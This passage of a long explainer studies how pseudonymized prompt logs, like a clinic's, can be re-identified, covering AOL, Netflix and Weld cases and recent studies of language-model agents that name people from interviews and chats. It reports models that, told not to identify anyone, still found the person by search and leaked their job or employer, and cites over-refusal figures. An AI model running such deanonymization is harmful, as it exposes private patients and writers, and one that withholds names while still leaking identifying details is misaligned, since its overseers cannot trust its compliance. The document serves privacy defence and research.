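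Narayanan and Shmatikov urge caution about the numbers because people with distinctive usernames on both sites may be easier to match than others. In a separate experiment with parts of one network, the process either spread to a large share of the accounts or died out after a few dozen correct matches, depending on how many pairs it started with.

A clinic's log is much harder to attack this way. The average Twitter account in the study had about 38 connections, while Keller has three, and two of those are doctors who appear with many other patients. An attacker would also need a second, named map of the same relationships. A law firm's or bank's log is more exposed because the same directors, partners and companies repeatedly appear together, and public registers list many of these connections by name. An attacker could use a few names that the detector missed in such a log as the starting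 pairs.

Naveed and colleagues describe an earlier attack on encrypted search that relied on how often pairs of keywords occur together. Other researchers later found this attack too inaccurate to use unless the attacker already knew most of the underlying data.

### Dates and labels

Every stored prompt has a time, but a consistent token links one person's dates into a series. The reader can see that somebody wrote about PERSON_7F3A in early June and returned to her twice over the following month, and that a different user took over on 10 July. This order may suggest that the insurance dispute led to the change of antidepressant, which could be wrong. A reader who also has the appointment book can use the series to narrow down who she is, because many patients visited the clinic on 10 July but few of them were also there on 9 June and 24 June.

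The label in a token shows what kind of thing it replaces. PERSON, ID and EMAIL reveal little that the sentence doesn't already show. A number can reveal slightly more. [PERSON_7] shows that the gateway had already labelled six other people, which is usually harmless within one conversation. Narrow labels are riskier. If the gateway replaced a doctor's name with [PSYCHIATRIST_2], it would disclose that the patient is receiving psychiatric treatment.

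Removing the labels may not hide the category either. The database system that Naveed and colleagues simulated also concealed its column names. They tried to identify each column by counting its distinct values and, where several columns had similar counts, comparing the frequencies of the values with the reference data. At all 200 hospitals, this distinguished the column for patients' sex from the one for whether they had died. Race, type of admission and method of payment have six values each, and the comparison picked the right column for them at 116 to 152 hospitals.

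### What the surrounding words give away

So far the reader has used little of the text, but a language model can use all of it to infer personal details that no sentence states. Suppose the clinic's gateway also replaced "church organist" and "Lindenried". A model could still easily work out Keller's job if the referral says that she can't feel the keys of the lower manual and has missed two Sunday services. Conversation C contains no birth date, job or village, but the drug and dose suggest depression or an anxiety disorder.

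*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early measurement of how well language models infer personal details from text. It tested nine models on comments from 520 Reddit profiles, asking them to infer eight details about the writers, such as age, income and place of residence. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, guessed correctly on its first try 85.5% of the time. In one example, a commuter mentioned waiting at a junction to make a "hook turn", and GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where this manoeuvre is common.

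The 85.5% shows that GPT-4 nearly matched careful human readers, not that it could recover 85% of everything about a person. The researchers had no independent record of who the writers were, so they read the profiles themselves and scored the models only on details they were fairly certain of. That left 1,066 details, about two per profile out of a possible eight. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey of the field, points out that the risk is not unique to language models, since people can make the same inferences and the models mainly speed them up. Staab and colleagues estimate that the model needed a hundredth of the money and less than a hundredth of the time that human readers did.

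They then repeated the test after a commercial tool from Microsoft had masked names, places, organisations, dates, ages and numbers. GPT-4's accuracy for location fell from about 86% to 55%. It could still infer many locations because the tool left in words that implied a place without naming it. Accuracy dropped most, from 85% to 44%, for details the writer had all but stated. It dropped only from 69% to 62% for the few details that human readers had found hardest to infer.

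*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) reports longer profiles than earlier work, with a system using GPT-4 producing an average of 86 personal attributes per Reddit user. A large model is not always necessary. According to *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026), simple statistical classifiers could often predict a writer's country, gender or personality type from short, chat-like comments better than a naive guess would, though their performance depended on the topic.

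*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* provides the closest measurement for a clinic, since it studies chatbot conversations rather than forum comments. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) took 240 profiles from a US health survey and had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 play each person in a chat about their troubles, with instructions to keep personal information private by default. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 played the chatbot without seeing the profile. In a separate step, GPT-5.4 read the finished conversation and tried to infer 21 attributes, with up to three guesses for each.

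It found enough evidence to guess nine attributes per conversation. Its first guess was right 76.5% of the time, so a single conversation revealed about seven of the 21 attributes in the profile. Counting all three guesses raises this to 8.5, but some attributes have only three possible values, so three guesses are bound to include the right one.

Real people might talk differently, so the researchers ran the same inference on transcripts of real counselling sessions. The model inferred almost the same number of attributes, 9.1 per session, but the mix differed. The real transcripts came without profiles, so for these sessions the table shows how often the model guessed, but not how often it was right.

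| Attribute | Synthetic chats with a guess | First guess right | Real sessions with a guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health condition | 98% | 95% | 58% |
| Age | 47% | 87% | 88% |
| Marital status | 45% | 93% | 56% |
| Occupation | 45% | 65% | 26% |
| Sex | 25% | 100% | 86% |
| Region of the country | Under 1% | Right in the only case | 12% |

Compared with the synthetic chats, real clients revealed more about their age, sex and region, often in passing, and less about their symptoms. Wang and colleagues conclude that their synthetic chats probably overstate the exposure of mental health details and understate that of demographic ones. This is a problem for pseudonymization because age, sex and region help to single a person out. Short conversations were not much safer, since length explained only about 4% of the variation in how many attributes the model could infer from the synthetic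 chats.

A prompt from Keller's clinic differs from both kinds of text, because a professional writes it about somebody else. The secretary has no reason to withhold details and states outright that Keller is 55 and has had a fall. The figures for such prompts are unlikely to be lower.

Broad attributes such as age and sex narrow down who a person could be, but a public role can identify one person. *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling* (Boutet, Magnana and Sénéchal, 2025) treats any word that appears in only one patient's records as an indirect identifier, even an ordinary word such as "vertebra". "Organist" would be one in this clinic if no other patient there is an organist. A recogniser trained to find names would not target such words. Separate experiments test how well a model can then name the person by searching or matching.

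### Inference that helps and inference that harms

Whether an inference is harmful depends on who draws it and what they use it for. People use a language model partly because it can draw inferences. The secretary wants it to infer that an organist with a numb left hand may be unable to work, and to stress this in the letter. The physician wants it to infer what the antidepressant is for, so that it can warn about the new dose. The same inference about Keller's mental health could harm her if it reached her insurer or a curious neighbour at the reception desk.

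Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, found that users draw a similar line. The researchers showed 18 regular ChatGPT users 215 inferences from their own chat histories. The participants were mostly curious and at ease, and rated 166 of the inferences as accurate, but they saw little use in the system knowing 23 of those. Their reasons included that an inference wasn't needed for anything they had asked, belonged to another part of their lives, or was too sensitive.

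The recipient made a larger difference. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated their comfort at 3.75 when the AI company used an inference to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it, and 2.34 when outside services acting on the user's behalf used it. The sample is small and consists of people comfortable with AI, so the exact figures matter less than the gap. One participant explained that he had chosen to trade some privacy for help with his emails. Keller made no such choice, since the clinic's staff typed the prompts and she may not know that the provider exists.

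For each detail, the clinic can ask what it allows a reader to infer and whether the task needs it:

| Detail in the prompt | What a reader can infer | Does the task need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Numb left hand since a fall | A possible nerve injury | Yes, for the referral |
| Birth date | Her age, and a match with other records | The age, but not the exact date |
| Lindenried | Where she lives | No |
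| Church organist | Her public role, and probably who she is | Partly, because it explains why the hand matters |
| Antidepressant and dose | Her mental health | In conversation C only |

The village can easily be left out, but the job both identifies Keller and strengthens the letter. Grötzner and Tippe (2026), in *Operationalizing the Motivated Intruder*, found the same conflict in technical prompts. If an engineer asks about a fault and the only useful clue is an error code that one company uses, hiding the code protects the company but ruins the answer. Ordinary pattern matching rarely forces this choice because it misses most such details. In their tests it neutralised less than 5% of the risks to trade secrets, since the revealing details were descriptions with no name or number to match.

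## What re-identification studies found in records and search logs

A reader who infers that the patient in a prompt is a 55-year-old organist still has to identify the organist. In the closest published precedent, two reporters identified a woman from her queries in a 2006 search log.

### The AOL search log

AOL, an American internet company, posted a search log on a public research site at the end of July 2006. According to the World Privacy Forum's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2006), addressed to the FTC, the log contained 21,011,340 new queries from 657,426 accounts, or about 32 per account, made between March and May. AOL had replaced each user name with a number that stayed the same for all three months. Each line also gave the query, the time to the second and, if the user had clicked on a result, the website's address. AOL left the text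 of the queries almost unchanged.

In Search Engine Watch's *AOL Releases Search Data & Raises Privacy Concerns* (7 August 2006), the writer argued that the log was not private data because AOL had replaced the user names with numbers. The writer conceded that anyone could still follow a particular user, and might learn who it was if the queries contained personal details.

Two days later, Barbaro and Zeller (2006) named one such user in the New York Times article *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749*. She had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, homes sold in a housing development in the same county, and several people with the surname Arnold. The reporters followed these queries to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow, who recognised her searches when one of the reporters read some of them to her.

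Anybody might look for a landscaper in Lilburn, so that query alone would not have identified Arnold. The reporters could tell that one person had made all these searches because they shared the same number. Once they had her name, they could also link her to hundreds of other searches under that number, including "numb fingers" and "60 single men". The text of the searches was enough to identify her, so they didn't need AOL's record of which number belonged to which account. With the New York taxi data, an engineer had to reverse the hashes.

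Someone who correctly identified Arnold from her searches could still have drawn false conclusions about her health. She had looked up hand tremors, dry mouth and bipolar disorder, but she told the reporters that she often researched illnesses for her friends.

AOL withdrew the log after about a week and apologised. eWEEK's *AOL Screw-up Causes Search Data Spill* quotes a statement from AOL's spokesman that the release was "obviously not appropriately vetted". People had already copied the file before AOL withdrew it, and within days other websites let anyone search it by keyword or user number. AOL's chief technology officer resigned that month, and the company settled a class action over the release in 2013.

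The World Privacy Forum told the FTC that it had identified other users, with varying degrees of confidence. One had pasted part of a password reminder email into the search box, including the user's own name. Because all of a user's searches carried the same number, that query linked the name to searches that revealed a telephone number, a home address, medical problems and a doctor. A gateway makes the same kind of disclosure if it misses Keller's surname once beside PERSON_7F3A. The Forum also warned that a teacher who had told a pupil to look up a particular topic could recognise that search and then read all the pupil's others. It withheld the identities it had found to protect the users, so outsiders can't check how often it was right.

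Unlike AOL's numbers, which stood for the people typing the searches, PERSON_7F3A stands for somebody the secretary is writing about. The Forum's complaint also covers people who are the subject of a search. A doctor, a lawyer or a domestic violence shelter may search for somebody whose privacy they have a duty to protect, and a published log can expose that person as well as the searcher.

### Unique, matched or correctly named

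The reporters stopped after one user, so the AOL case gives no success rate. Studies of structured data, in which every record has the same fields, give percentages, but many of these count records that are unique or matched rather than people correctly named. A record is unique if nobody else in the data, or in the whole population, has the same details. A reader matches a record by finding one in another source that fits it. To name the person correctly, the reader also needs that source to contain names and the match to be right.

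The best-known uniqueness figure comes from Sweeney (2000), *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*. She used 1990 census counts of people in eight age bands for every American postcode, and estimated that birth date, sex and five-digit postcode were likely to make 87% of the population unique, or 216 million of 248 million people. The figure was 53% with town in place of postcode, and 18% with county.

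Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated Sweeney's calculation and got only 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. He could not explain the gap because he lacked details of Sweeney's method, but he suspected that the broad age bands in the 1990 tables had contributed. A rough calculation on John D. Cook's website, for a postcode with 25,000 inhabitants, gives about 64%. Golle's figures are safer to quote than Sweeney's, since he also published his method in enough detail for others to repeat.

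Golle's tables for 2000 gave the number of women and men of each age in each postcode. He assumed that births fall evenly over the year. If n women in a postcode were born in the same year, his formula implies that the expected share with a birthday to themselves is

(364/365)^(n − 1)

If Lindenried had 3,000 inhabitants, about 20 of them would be women born in 1971, and there would be a 95% chance that Keller was the only one of them with her birthday. In a town with 500 women born in 1971, the chance would be 25%.

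People are much harder to identify when a record gives only their year of birth instead of the full date. Golle found that sex, postcode and year of birth made just 0.2% of Americans unique, and that the typical person under 50 shared all three with about 200 people. If the gateway replaced Keller's birth date with her age, her details would match about 20 women in Lindenried, though a reader would still be able to identify her from the word "organist".

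Sweeney later tested how often people with unique details can be named. Volunteers in the Personal Genome Project had published genetic and health profiles without their names. Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013) reports that 579 of the 1,130 volunteers she reviewed had given their birth date, sex and postcode. Using voter lists and other public records, her team put names to 241 of them, or 42%. The project confirmed 97% of these names, counting nicknames and variants of first names. AboutMyInfo's *How unique am I?*, a page from Sweeney's own project, puts the share of correct names at 84 to 97%. Her team therefore correctly named 35 to 40% of the people who had given all three details, well below either estimate of uniqueness. One likely reason is that many people do not appear in the public records.

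### Film ratings and phone locations

Film ratings are less obviously identifying than birth dates or postcodes, and no single rating identifies anyone. In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental service, published 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. It removed the names and told subscribers that they probably couldn't reliably find even their own records, because it had released only a small sample and altered the data.

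Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, tested re-identification by taking a few ratings and dates from a subscriber's record, adding errors, and searching the whole dataset for the best match. Their program gave more weight to films that few people had rated. It accepted the best match only if it scored clearly higher than the next.

| What the searcher knows about a subscriber | Records singled out |
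|---|---|
| Eight ratings, two of them possibly wrong, with dates up to 14 days out | 99% |
| Two ratings, with dates up to three days out | 68% |
| Eight ratings of films outside the 500 most popular, two of them possibly wrong, and no dates | 84% |

These percentages measure uniqueness, because the clues came from the Netflix records themselves. Narayanan and Shmatikov also compared the records with the public ratings of a few dozen users of IMDb, a film website, and found two convincing matches. The best candidate was 28 standard deviations ahead of the next in one match and 15 in the other, compared with no more than 2 for nearly all the remaining users. One of the two Netflix records contained strong clues to the subscriber's politics and religion that were not in his public ratings. But the researchers could not confirm either match, and they warned that the sample was too small to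 estimate how many IMDb users they could have found.

Places and times in phone location records can single people out just as films can. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues reported in 2013 that four points, each a place and a time, were enough to make 95% of the people in a mobile phone dataset unique. The survey *Mobile Network Data for Public Health* describes this as a way to identify users "with an accuracy of 95%", which confuses being unique with being named. To name someone from the four points, a reader would first have to know where that person had been on four occasions.

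Larger datasets protect people less than one might expect. Uniqueness falls as a dataset grows, because more people might share the same points, but it falls more and more slowly. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* measured how fast uniqueness was falling at about one million people and assumed that rate would continue, which gives a lower limit on uniqueness in larger datasets. By this estimate, four points would make at least 73% of 20 million people unique, and five points at least 90%.

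### The dispute over Governor Weld

In the 1990s, the Group Insurance Commission, a Massachusetts agency, released the insurance records of 135,000 patients. Sweeney paid $20 for the Cambridge voter list, which contained the names, addresses, birth dates, sex and postcodes of 54,805 voters, including William Weld, the state's governor. Sweeney needed only his birth date, sex and postcode to match him to a hospital record.

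Barth-Jones published a critical re-examination of the case in 2012. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, count him among several critics who argue that datasets are always incomplete, so nobody can be sure a match is the right person. A voter list, for example, leaves out unregistered people, so an unregistered man in Cambridge with Weld's birth date and postcode could have been the patient. The critics conclude that people in such data can plausibly deny that a record is theirs, and that this lowers the risk.

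Rocher and colleagues answered by calculating how likely a match is to be right. If k other people share the details, a match has one chance in k + 1 of being right. Averaging over all possible values of k gives the second of these formulas:

ξ = (1 − p)^(n − 1)

κ = (1 − (1 − p)^n) / (np)

Here n is the size of the population and p the probability that a randomly chosen person has the details in question. ξ is the chance that the person is unique, and κ the chance that the match is right. Rocher and colleagues estimate p with a statistical model, fitted to a sample, of how common each detail is and which details tend to occur together.

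For Weld, the chance that no one else shared his details (ξ) was 58%. The formula implies a chance of about 32% that exactly one other person shared them, in which case the match would be right half the time. Adding the rarer cases with two or more such people brings the overall chance of a correct match (κ) to 77%.

The critics therefore had reason to doubt the match, since those three details alone left nearly one chance in four that Sweeney had the wrong man. More details quickly reduce that doubt. Weld had five children, and if the medical records had included that number, the chance of a correct match would have been 99.8%. Rocher and colleagues estimate that 15 demographic details would make 99.98% of people in Massachusetts unique. They named nobody, and a reader would have to know all 15 details about a person to pick out that person's record this way.

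They also tested the model on small samples from 210 populations drawn from census and survey data. When a model trained on 1% of a population rated someone more than 95% likely to be unique, it was wrong about 7% of the time on average. This is good evidence against relying on leaving records out of a dataset to protect the people in it.

The model is based on random sampling, but a prompt log isn't a random sample because difficult cases take more prompts. Even if it were, missing records would give Keller little protection from the clinic's staff, who can check the patient list for anyone else with her birth date.

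### How badly protected was the data?

For *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*, El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011) searched the literature up to October 2010 and found 14 attacks that had re-identified people. In 12 of these, the data did not meet any existing standard for de-identification. Weld's record, for instance, still had his full birth date and postcode, and AOL had left the text of the queries unchanged.

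On average, the attacks succeeded for 26% of records, and for 34% in the studies of health data. The 95% confidence intervals were very wide, at 5 to 48% and 0 to 74%. Many of the studies were small, and some attackers tried to identify as many people as possible while others stopped after one. The review therefore counts the AOL case as one success among 657,000 users. The average is not a useful estimate of the risk in any particular dataset.

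The review includes only one attack on health data that had been de-identified to a standard. The US health department commissioned it to test the Safe Harbor rule, which requires removing 18 kinds of detail, including names, all parts of a date except the year, and most places smaller than a state. The researchers correctly identified 2 of 15,000 people, or 0.013%. Future of Privacy Forum's *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* makes a similar argument about the Personal Genome Project, calling Sweeney's work important but not an indictment of de-identification.

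El Emam and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too thin to tell whether de-identification works. They pointed out that researchers may not publish failed attacks and that companies may hide successful ones. El Emam, the review's lead author, also had a commercial interest in the subject. *Correction* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2015) added to the declared interests that he had founded a company called Privacy Analytics. All the authors did consulting work on de-identification.

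The review and the calculation by Rocher and colleagues are compatible, because the Weld calculation starts from a full birth date and a five-digit postcode, and Safe Harbor removes both. Keller's first prompt contains her birth date and her village, so the clinic can't rely on the 0.013% figure.

### Which findings apply to prompts

| Evidence | What it depends on | Does it apply to prompts with a constant token? |
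|---|---|---|
| AOL queries | Free text joined by one number | Yes, most directly |
| Netflix ratings | Many details in one record, few of them common | The reasoning does, but not the percentages |
| Phone locations | Exact places and times in a fixed format | Only if the prompts record where somebody was and when |
| Birth date, sex and postcode | Three exact fields and a list with names | To any prompt that contains all three, whatever the token |
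| Rocher and colleagues' model | Fixed fields and a random sample | The reasoning about extra details does, but not the percentages |
| Safe Harbor test | Records without exact dates or small places | Only if the gateway removes these too |

A gateway would have made the AOL reporters' work harder. It would probably have replaced the surname Arnold, but without a rule for places, it would have left Lilburn and the name of the housing development. The reporters would then have had to search one neighbourhood for a woman with several dogs, which might have taken a few telephone calls or might have failed.

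Rocher and colleagues mention a later case than AOL's, in which journalists in 2016 identified politicians in the browsing histories of three million Germans and uncovered medical information and sexual preferences. A browsing history grows longer with use, as does a prompt log under a constant token.

The Netflix study helps explain why such logs are hard to protect. Anything a reader knows about a person can help find that person's record, so Narayanan and Shmatikov did not divide details in advance into identifying and harmless ones. The organ in Lindenried makes Keller's prompts easier to find, just as a film that hardly anybody has rated makes a Netflix record easier to find. A colleague who knows that she fell in May and quarrelled with her insurer in June has two approximate dates to look for.

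If each conversation used a new token, the colleague would have to match each conversation separately, and conversation C has little to match because it mentions only a drug and its dose.

The older studies don't support a reliable percentage for the risk of re-identification from medical free text, because they hardly examined such text. According to *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* (2025), none of the six attacks on health data in El Emam and colleagues' review involved clinical text. *Proposal of a procedure to stratify the reidentification risk of medical data* (2026), whose literature search ran to November 2024, concentrates on tables because most medical data come in that form.

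## Re-identification of conversations with language models

Reporters identified Thelma Arnold by reading her searches themselves, and the researchers who studied Netflix wrote a program for one kind of data. In 2026, several research groups used language models for re-identification, because these models can read free text, search the web and compare what they find. Some of the studies used real conversations with chatbots, which are the closest published material to a clinic's prompts.

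### Naming people from interviews

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews, conducted by its model, about how professionals use AI at work, after removing some identifying details. The interviews with 125 scientists included a request to describe a recent research project from the first idea to the result. A detailed description of a project can identify the scientist even after such details are removed.

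Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, had a language model pick out the 24 interviews in which scientists mentioned published work. A second model with web search then looked for the publications and rated its confidence in each match. It gave its highest rating to seven interviews. Li compared the methods, results, timeline and make-up of the team by hand with those in the publications and accepted six. The project in the seventh was probably still under review, so there was no publication to compare. Some of the six were theses, which identify the speaker because they have a single author. A paper with several authors only narrows the search to those people. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

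Six is 25% of 24, but about 5% of all 125 scientists. Li's check is good evidence but not proof, because none of the scientists confirmed a match. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, 2026) and Ko, Jeong and colleagues (*From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, 2026) ran their own software on the scientists' interviews. Wen and Li (*AgentDoxx*, 2026) extended the test to all 1,250 interviews.

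| Study | Interviews searched | Matches accepted | How the researchers checked them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 scientists | 6 | By hand, against the publications |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 scientists | 9, after rejecting 2 | By hand, against academic profiles |
| Ko and colleagues | From the 125 scientists | 6 | By hand, requiring several clues and public evidence |
| Wen and Li | All 1,250 | 43 | The same person in at least three of four runs |

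Repeated runs filter out random errors, but a model can make the same mistake all four times. Wen and Li therefore built a test with known answers. They had a model write an artificial interview for each of 822 people who had answered questions on Reddit under their own names, using public facts about that person. Reviewers then removed names and other direct identifiers. People who tried to tell these interviews from real ones did no better than chance.

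The five best model configurations named the right person in 47 to 48% of the artificial interviews. When one of the six strongest configurations reported high confidence, it was right 89 to 97% of the time, so an attacker could discard most of the wrong answers without checking them. Without web search, three models with downloadable weights named 15 to 28% of the people from what they had learned in training.

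These percentages don't apply to patients in general, because everyone in the test had a public presence. The configurations confidently and correctly named an average of 51% of the professors but only 6% of the actors, perhaps because many actors share each film credit. Identifying Keller would depend largely on whether the parish website names its organist.

Ko and colleagues also tested 30 real ChatGPT conversations from their own research group. They replaced names, email addresses and file paths with placeholders and gave the whole set to a model with web search. The model correctly named one member of the group by combining an affiliation, a research topic, a rough location and dated events with public career histories. The researchers could confirm the answer because the group had at most 12 users. Of the tests described here, this one most resembles the use of a gateway that masks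 direct identifiers, but one identification is too few to estimate a rate.

### Matching profiles among thousands of candidates

An attacker who already has texts by named people can look for the same people in a pseudonymous collection. Lermen and colleagues built a program that does this by having a language model summarise what each user has written. Another model turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The program finds the candidates with the closest embeddings, and a stronger model chooses one of them or gives no answer.

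Precision here is the share of the program's answers that were right, and recall the share of the people sought whom it matched correctly. Requiring more confidence before answering raises precision and lowers recall. The researchers ran three tests:

- **LinkedIn and Hacker News.** The program looked for 987 people with LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 accounts on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. These people had linked the two accounts publicly, and the researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers.
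- **Film forums.** It matched what 9,781 Reddit users wrote in the site's main film forum with what they wrote in smaller ones.
- **Earlier and later comments.** It matched 5,000 Reddit users' older comments with their newer ones, after the researchers had removed a year's comments in between.

For comparison, they adapted the method from the Netflix study, which uses no language model for the matching.

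| Test | Candidates | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision | Netflix method, recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn and Hacker News | 89,000 | 54% | 45% | 0.1% |
| Film forums | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Earlier and later comments | 10,000 | 67% | 38% | 0.2% |

Among the large tests, the highest recall at 90% precision was 68%, in the LinkedIn test with only 1,000 candidates. Language models outperformed the Netflix method partly because they can read free text, which gives them far more to compare. In the LinkedIn test, the Netflix method used a fixed list of 332 attributes, such as employers and programming languages. In the test of earlier and later comments, it used only the names of the forums each person had used.

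All three tests guaranteed that the person sought was among the candidates. In practice an attacker often doesn't know this, and every search for an absent person is a chance to name somebody wrongly. Lermen and colleagues express this as

precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of the people sought who are in the collection. T is the share of these whom the program matches correctly, and M is the share it matches to somebody else. F is the share of people not in the collection for whom it still names somebody. Suppose T is 50% and both M and F are 2%. Precision is then 96% if everybody sought is in the collection, 71% if one in ten is, and 20% if one in a hundred is. π is high for a receptionist searching the clinic's log for a known patient and low for somebody working through a telephone directory.

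Lermen and colleagues estimate that a simpler version of their program could still match about 9% of the people present at 90% precision, even if only one person in 10,000 were present. But they tested it with only 5,000 absent people, and the formula gives 90% precision only if the program matched none of them to anyone. If its true error rate were one in 5,000, precision would be about 4%.

They also warn that their recall figures may be too high for ordinary users. People who link their accounts publicly may not care much about anonymity, and two halves of one account resemble each other more than two separate accounts belonging to the same person would. They cite earlier research in which even the best models struggled to identify people in anonymized court decisions.

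### Recognising who wrote an anonymous prompt

Some companies let people use a language model through a proxy, which forwards their prompts without their names or internet addresses. The provider still receives the text, and it may have older conversations from the same people's own accounts. Pham and colleagues grouped WildChat's conversations by hashed internet address and browser, and tested whether a provider could use the old conversations to recognise who wrote the anonymous ones.

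They used two collections of conversations, WildChat and SWE-Chat. SWE-Chat contains conversations between programmers and AI coding tools, and they removed usernames, project names, file paths and web addresses from it. In each collection, they treated the newest quarter of the conversations as anonymous and gave the simulated provider some or all of the older ones, labeled by author. The simplest attack compares embeddings and attributes each anonymous conversation to the author of the most similar known one, or to a stranger if the match is too uncertain.

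Two rates describe the result:

identification rate = known users with at least one conversation correctly attributed / all known users in the test

false acceptance rate = strangers with at least one conversation attributed to a known user / all strangers in the test

The attacker can lower the false acceptance rate by requiring more certainty before accepting a match, but then identifies fewer known users. The table shows the results when the attacker wrongly accepts 10% of strangers.

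| Collection | Known users in the test | Identified | Identified by random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Chat | About 30 | About 50 to 75% | At most 5% |
| WildChat | About 500 to 1,500 | Up to about 10% | At most 1% |

With so few programmers, the difference between 50 and 75% is only seven or eight people. The programmers also had about four times as many conversations each as the WildChat users, and they probably returned to the same projects. A weakness of WildChat is that its users are presumed identities rather than accounts.

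Both rates count a person after a single attribution, so they don't measure the chance of recognising any one conversation. If an attacker had a 5% chance of correctly attributing each conversation, and the chances were independent, they would correctly attribute at least one of a user's 20 conversations 64% of the time, but most of that user's conversations would still be unattributed.

When Pham and colleagues left a time gap between the known and anonymous conversations, the attacker's identification rate fell, though it stayed well above chance. Giving the attacker more history did not reliably help, because it also added more candidate authors.

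A provider with no identified history can still try to sort anonymous conversations into groups by author. For each conversation, the researchers calculated what share of its group came from the same author, and what share of that author's conversations were in the group. They averaged the first share over all conversations to get a precision P and the second to get a recall R, and combined them into one score:

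F = 2PR / (P + R)

A score of 1 means that every group contains all of one author's conversations and nobody else's. The sorting programs scored about 0.45 to 0.6 on SWE-Chat and 0.4 to 0.5 on WildChat. Shuffling the groups, putting each conversation in its own group, and putting all conversations in one group scored between 0.1 and 0.3.

All of these results concern the person typing, who at Keller's clinic would be the secretary, not the patient. The method could also group prompts about one patient if they described the same symptoms, but Pham and colleagues did not test this.

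### Scrubbing and rewriting the text

Pham and colleagues repeated the attack after cleaning the conversations in several ways. One method used a scrubber from OpenAnonymity, an anonymous proxy service. The scrubber uses a language model to replace names, organisations, projects and places with stable placeholders such as [PERSON_1], and to remove signatures, emoji, catchphrases and other personal habits. Another method used StyleRemix, a program that rewrote every prompt in a formal register and the active voice.

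Neither program made a meaningful difference to how many users the attacker identified. One reason is that the measure counts a user as protected only if the defence disguises every one of their conversations. Another is that both programs are meant to preserve the request. A programmer who spends weeks on an unusual fault still describes the same fault after the project's name has been replaced with [PROJECT_1]. A judge model rated how much of each request survived on a scale from 1 to 5, and the scrubber averaged about 4.8.

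A third method, DP-MLM, replaced words at random under a mathematical privacy rule. It made the programmers' conversations unintelligible, yet the attacker still identified about 40 to 50% of them. The researchers' own defence adds a misleading final message meant to make the embedding model encode the wrong topic. It lowered the grouping scores more than any other method but hardly affected attribution. The researchers concede that an attacker who expects such messages could find them.

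Many interviews also remained recognisable after names were masked. Wen and Li applied Presidio to 143 of their artificial interviews, in each of which at least one model had identified the person from the original text. Average accuracy across 12 configurations fell from 75% to 62%, and at least one configuration still named the right person in 85% of the interviews. Li, Wen and Li (2026) found in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* that Presidio left 26 to 40 of 53 identifiable transcripts of real interviews open to the attack, depending on the model. Many of the clues were ordinary phrases that a name detector would not mark, such as a role mentioned with a project and a number of years.

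The strongest attackers were also recent models. Given web search and the unmasked versions of the same 143 interviews, GPT-4.1 Mini, released in April 2025, named 42% of the people, and GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026, named 95%. A clinic that tests its gateway against an older model may therefore underestimate the current risk of re-identification.

### Naming people during ordinary analysis

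In the studies so far, the researchers set out to identify people. Ko and colleagues also tested whether a model would identify someone while working on another task. They wrote 60 pairs of small tables. Each pair had one table of named people and one of anonymous records, and exactly one person appeared in both. In one example, an analyst asks whether customers who write many product reviews also spend more money. Answering doesn't require a name, but a model that compares the tables may notice which customer wrote the anonymous reviews.

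The researchers gave each model three requests: an ordinary analysis, a search for anyone who appeared in both tables, and a search for one specified person. They then repeated the tests with a system prompt (a standing instruction) that forbade the model to link anonymous records to named ones and told it to offer group statistics instead. The table shows how often each model identified the match, without and with that instruction.

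| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis | 40%, then 5% | 13%, then 0% | 77%, then 7% |
| Find anyone in both tables | 48%, then 7% | 85%, then 0% | 92%, then 7% |
| Find a specified person | 72%, then 20% | 85%, then 2% | 98%, then 3% |

Something similar could happen at the clinic if a manager gave a model the pseudonymized log and the appointment book and asked why insurance appeals take so long. The answer might also identify PERSON_7F3A as Maria Keller. The percentages come from an easy test, with ten records in each table and clues chosen to make one match stand out.

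The instruction worked well but lowered task-completion scores. For ordinary analysis, the score fell from 0.97 to 0.92 with Claude 4.5 and from 0.87 to 0.77 with GPT-5. When the user asked for a specified person, Claude 4.5's score fell from 0.99 to 0.45, which Ko and colleagues attribute to excessive refusal.

Wen and Li found that telling models not to identify anyone restrains what they write more than what they look up. With that instruction, average accuracy on the 143 interviews fell from 75% to 22%. But in 37% of the cases where a model declined to give a name, its searches had returned the right one. In 58% of those cases, the answer still described the person's job, employer or other distinguishing details. One model never gave a correct name, although its searches had found the person in 62% of the interviews. Searching may also disclose the clues to another company, since the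 search service receives the queries.

A clinic can use such an instruction to keep its own staff from identifying people by accident. It does not protect against an intruder, who can choose the model and write the instructions.

### What a constant token would add

These studies mostly measure what a text's content and style reveal once someone has decided which pieces belong together. None of them compares the same conversations with and without a constant token. The table shows how each attacker received the text.

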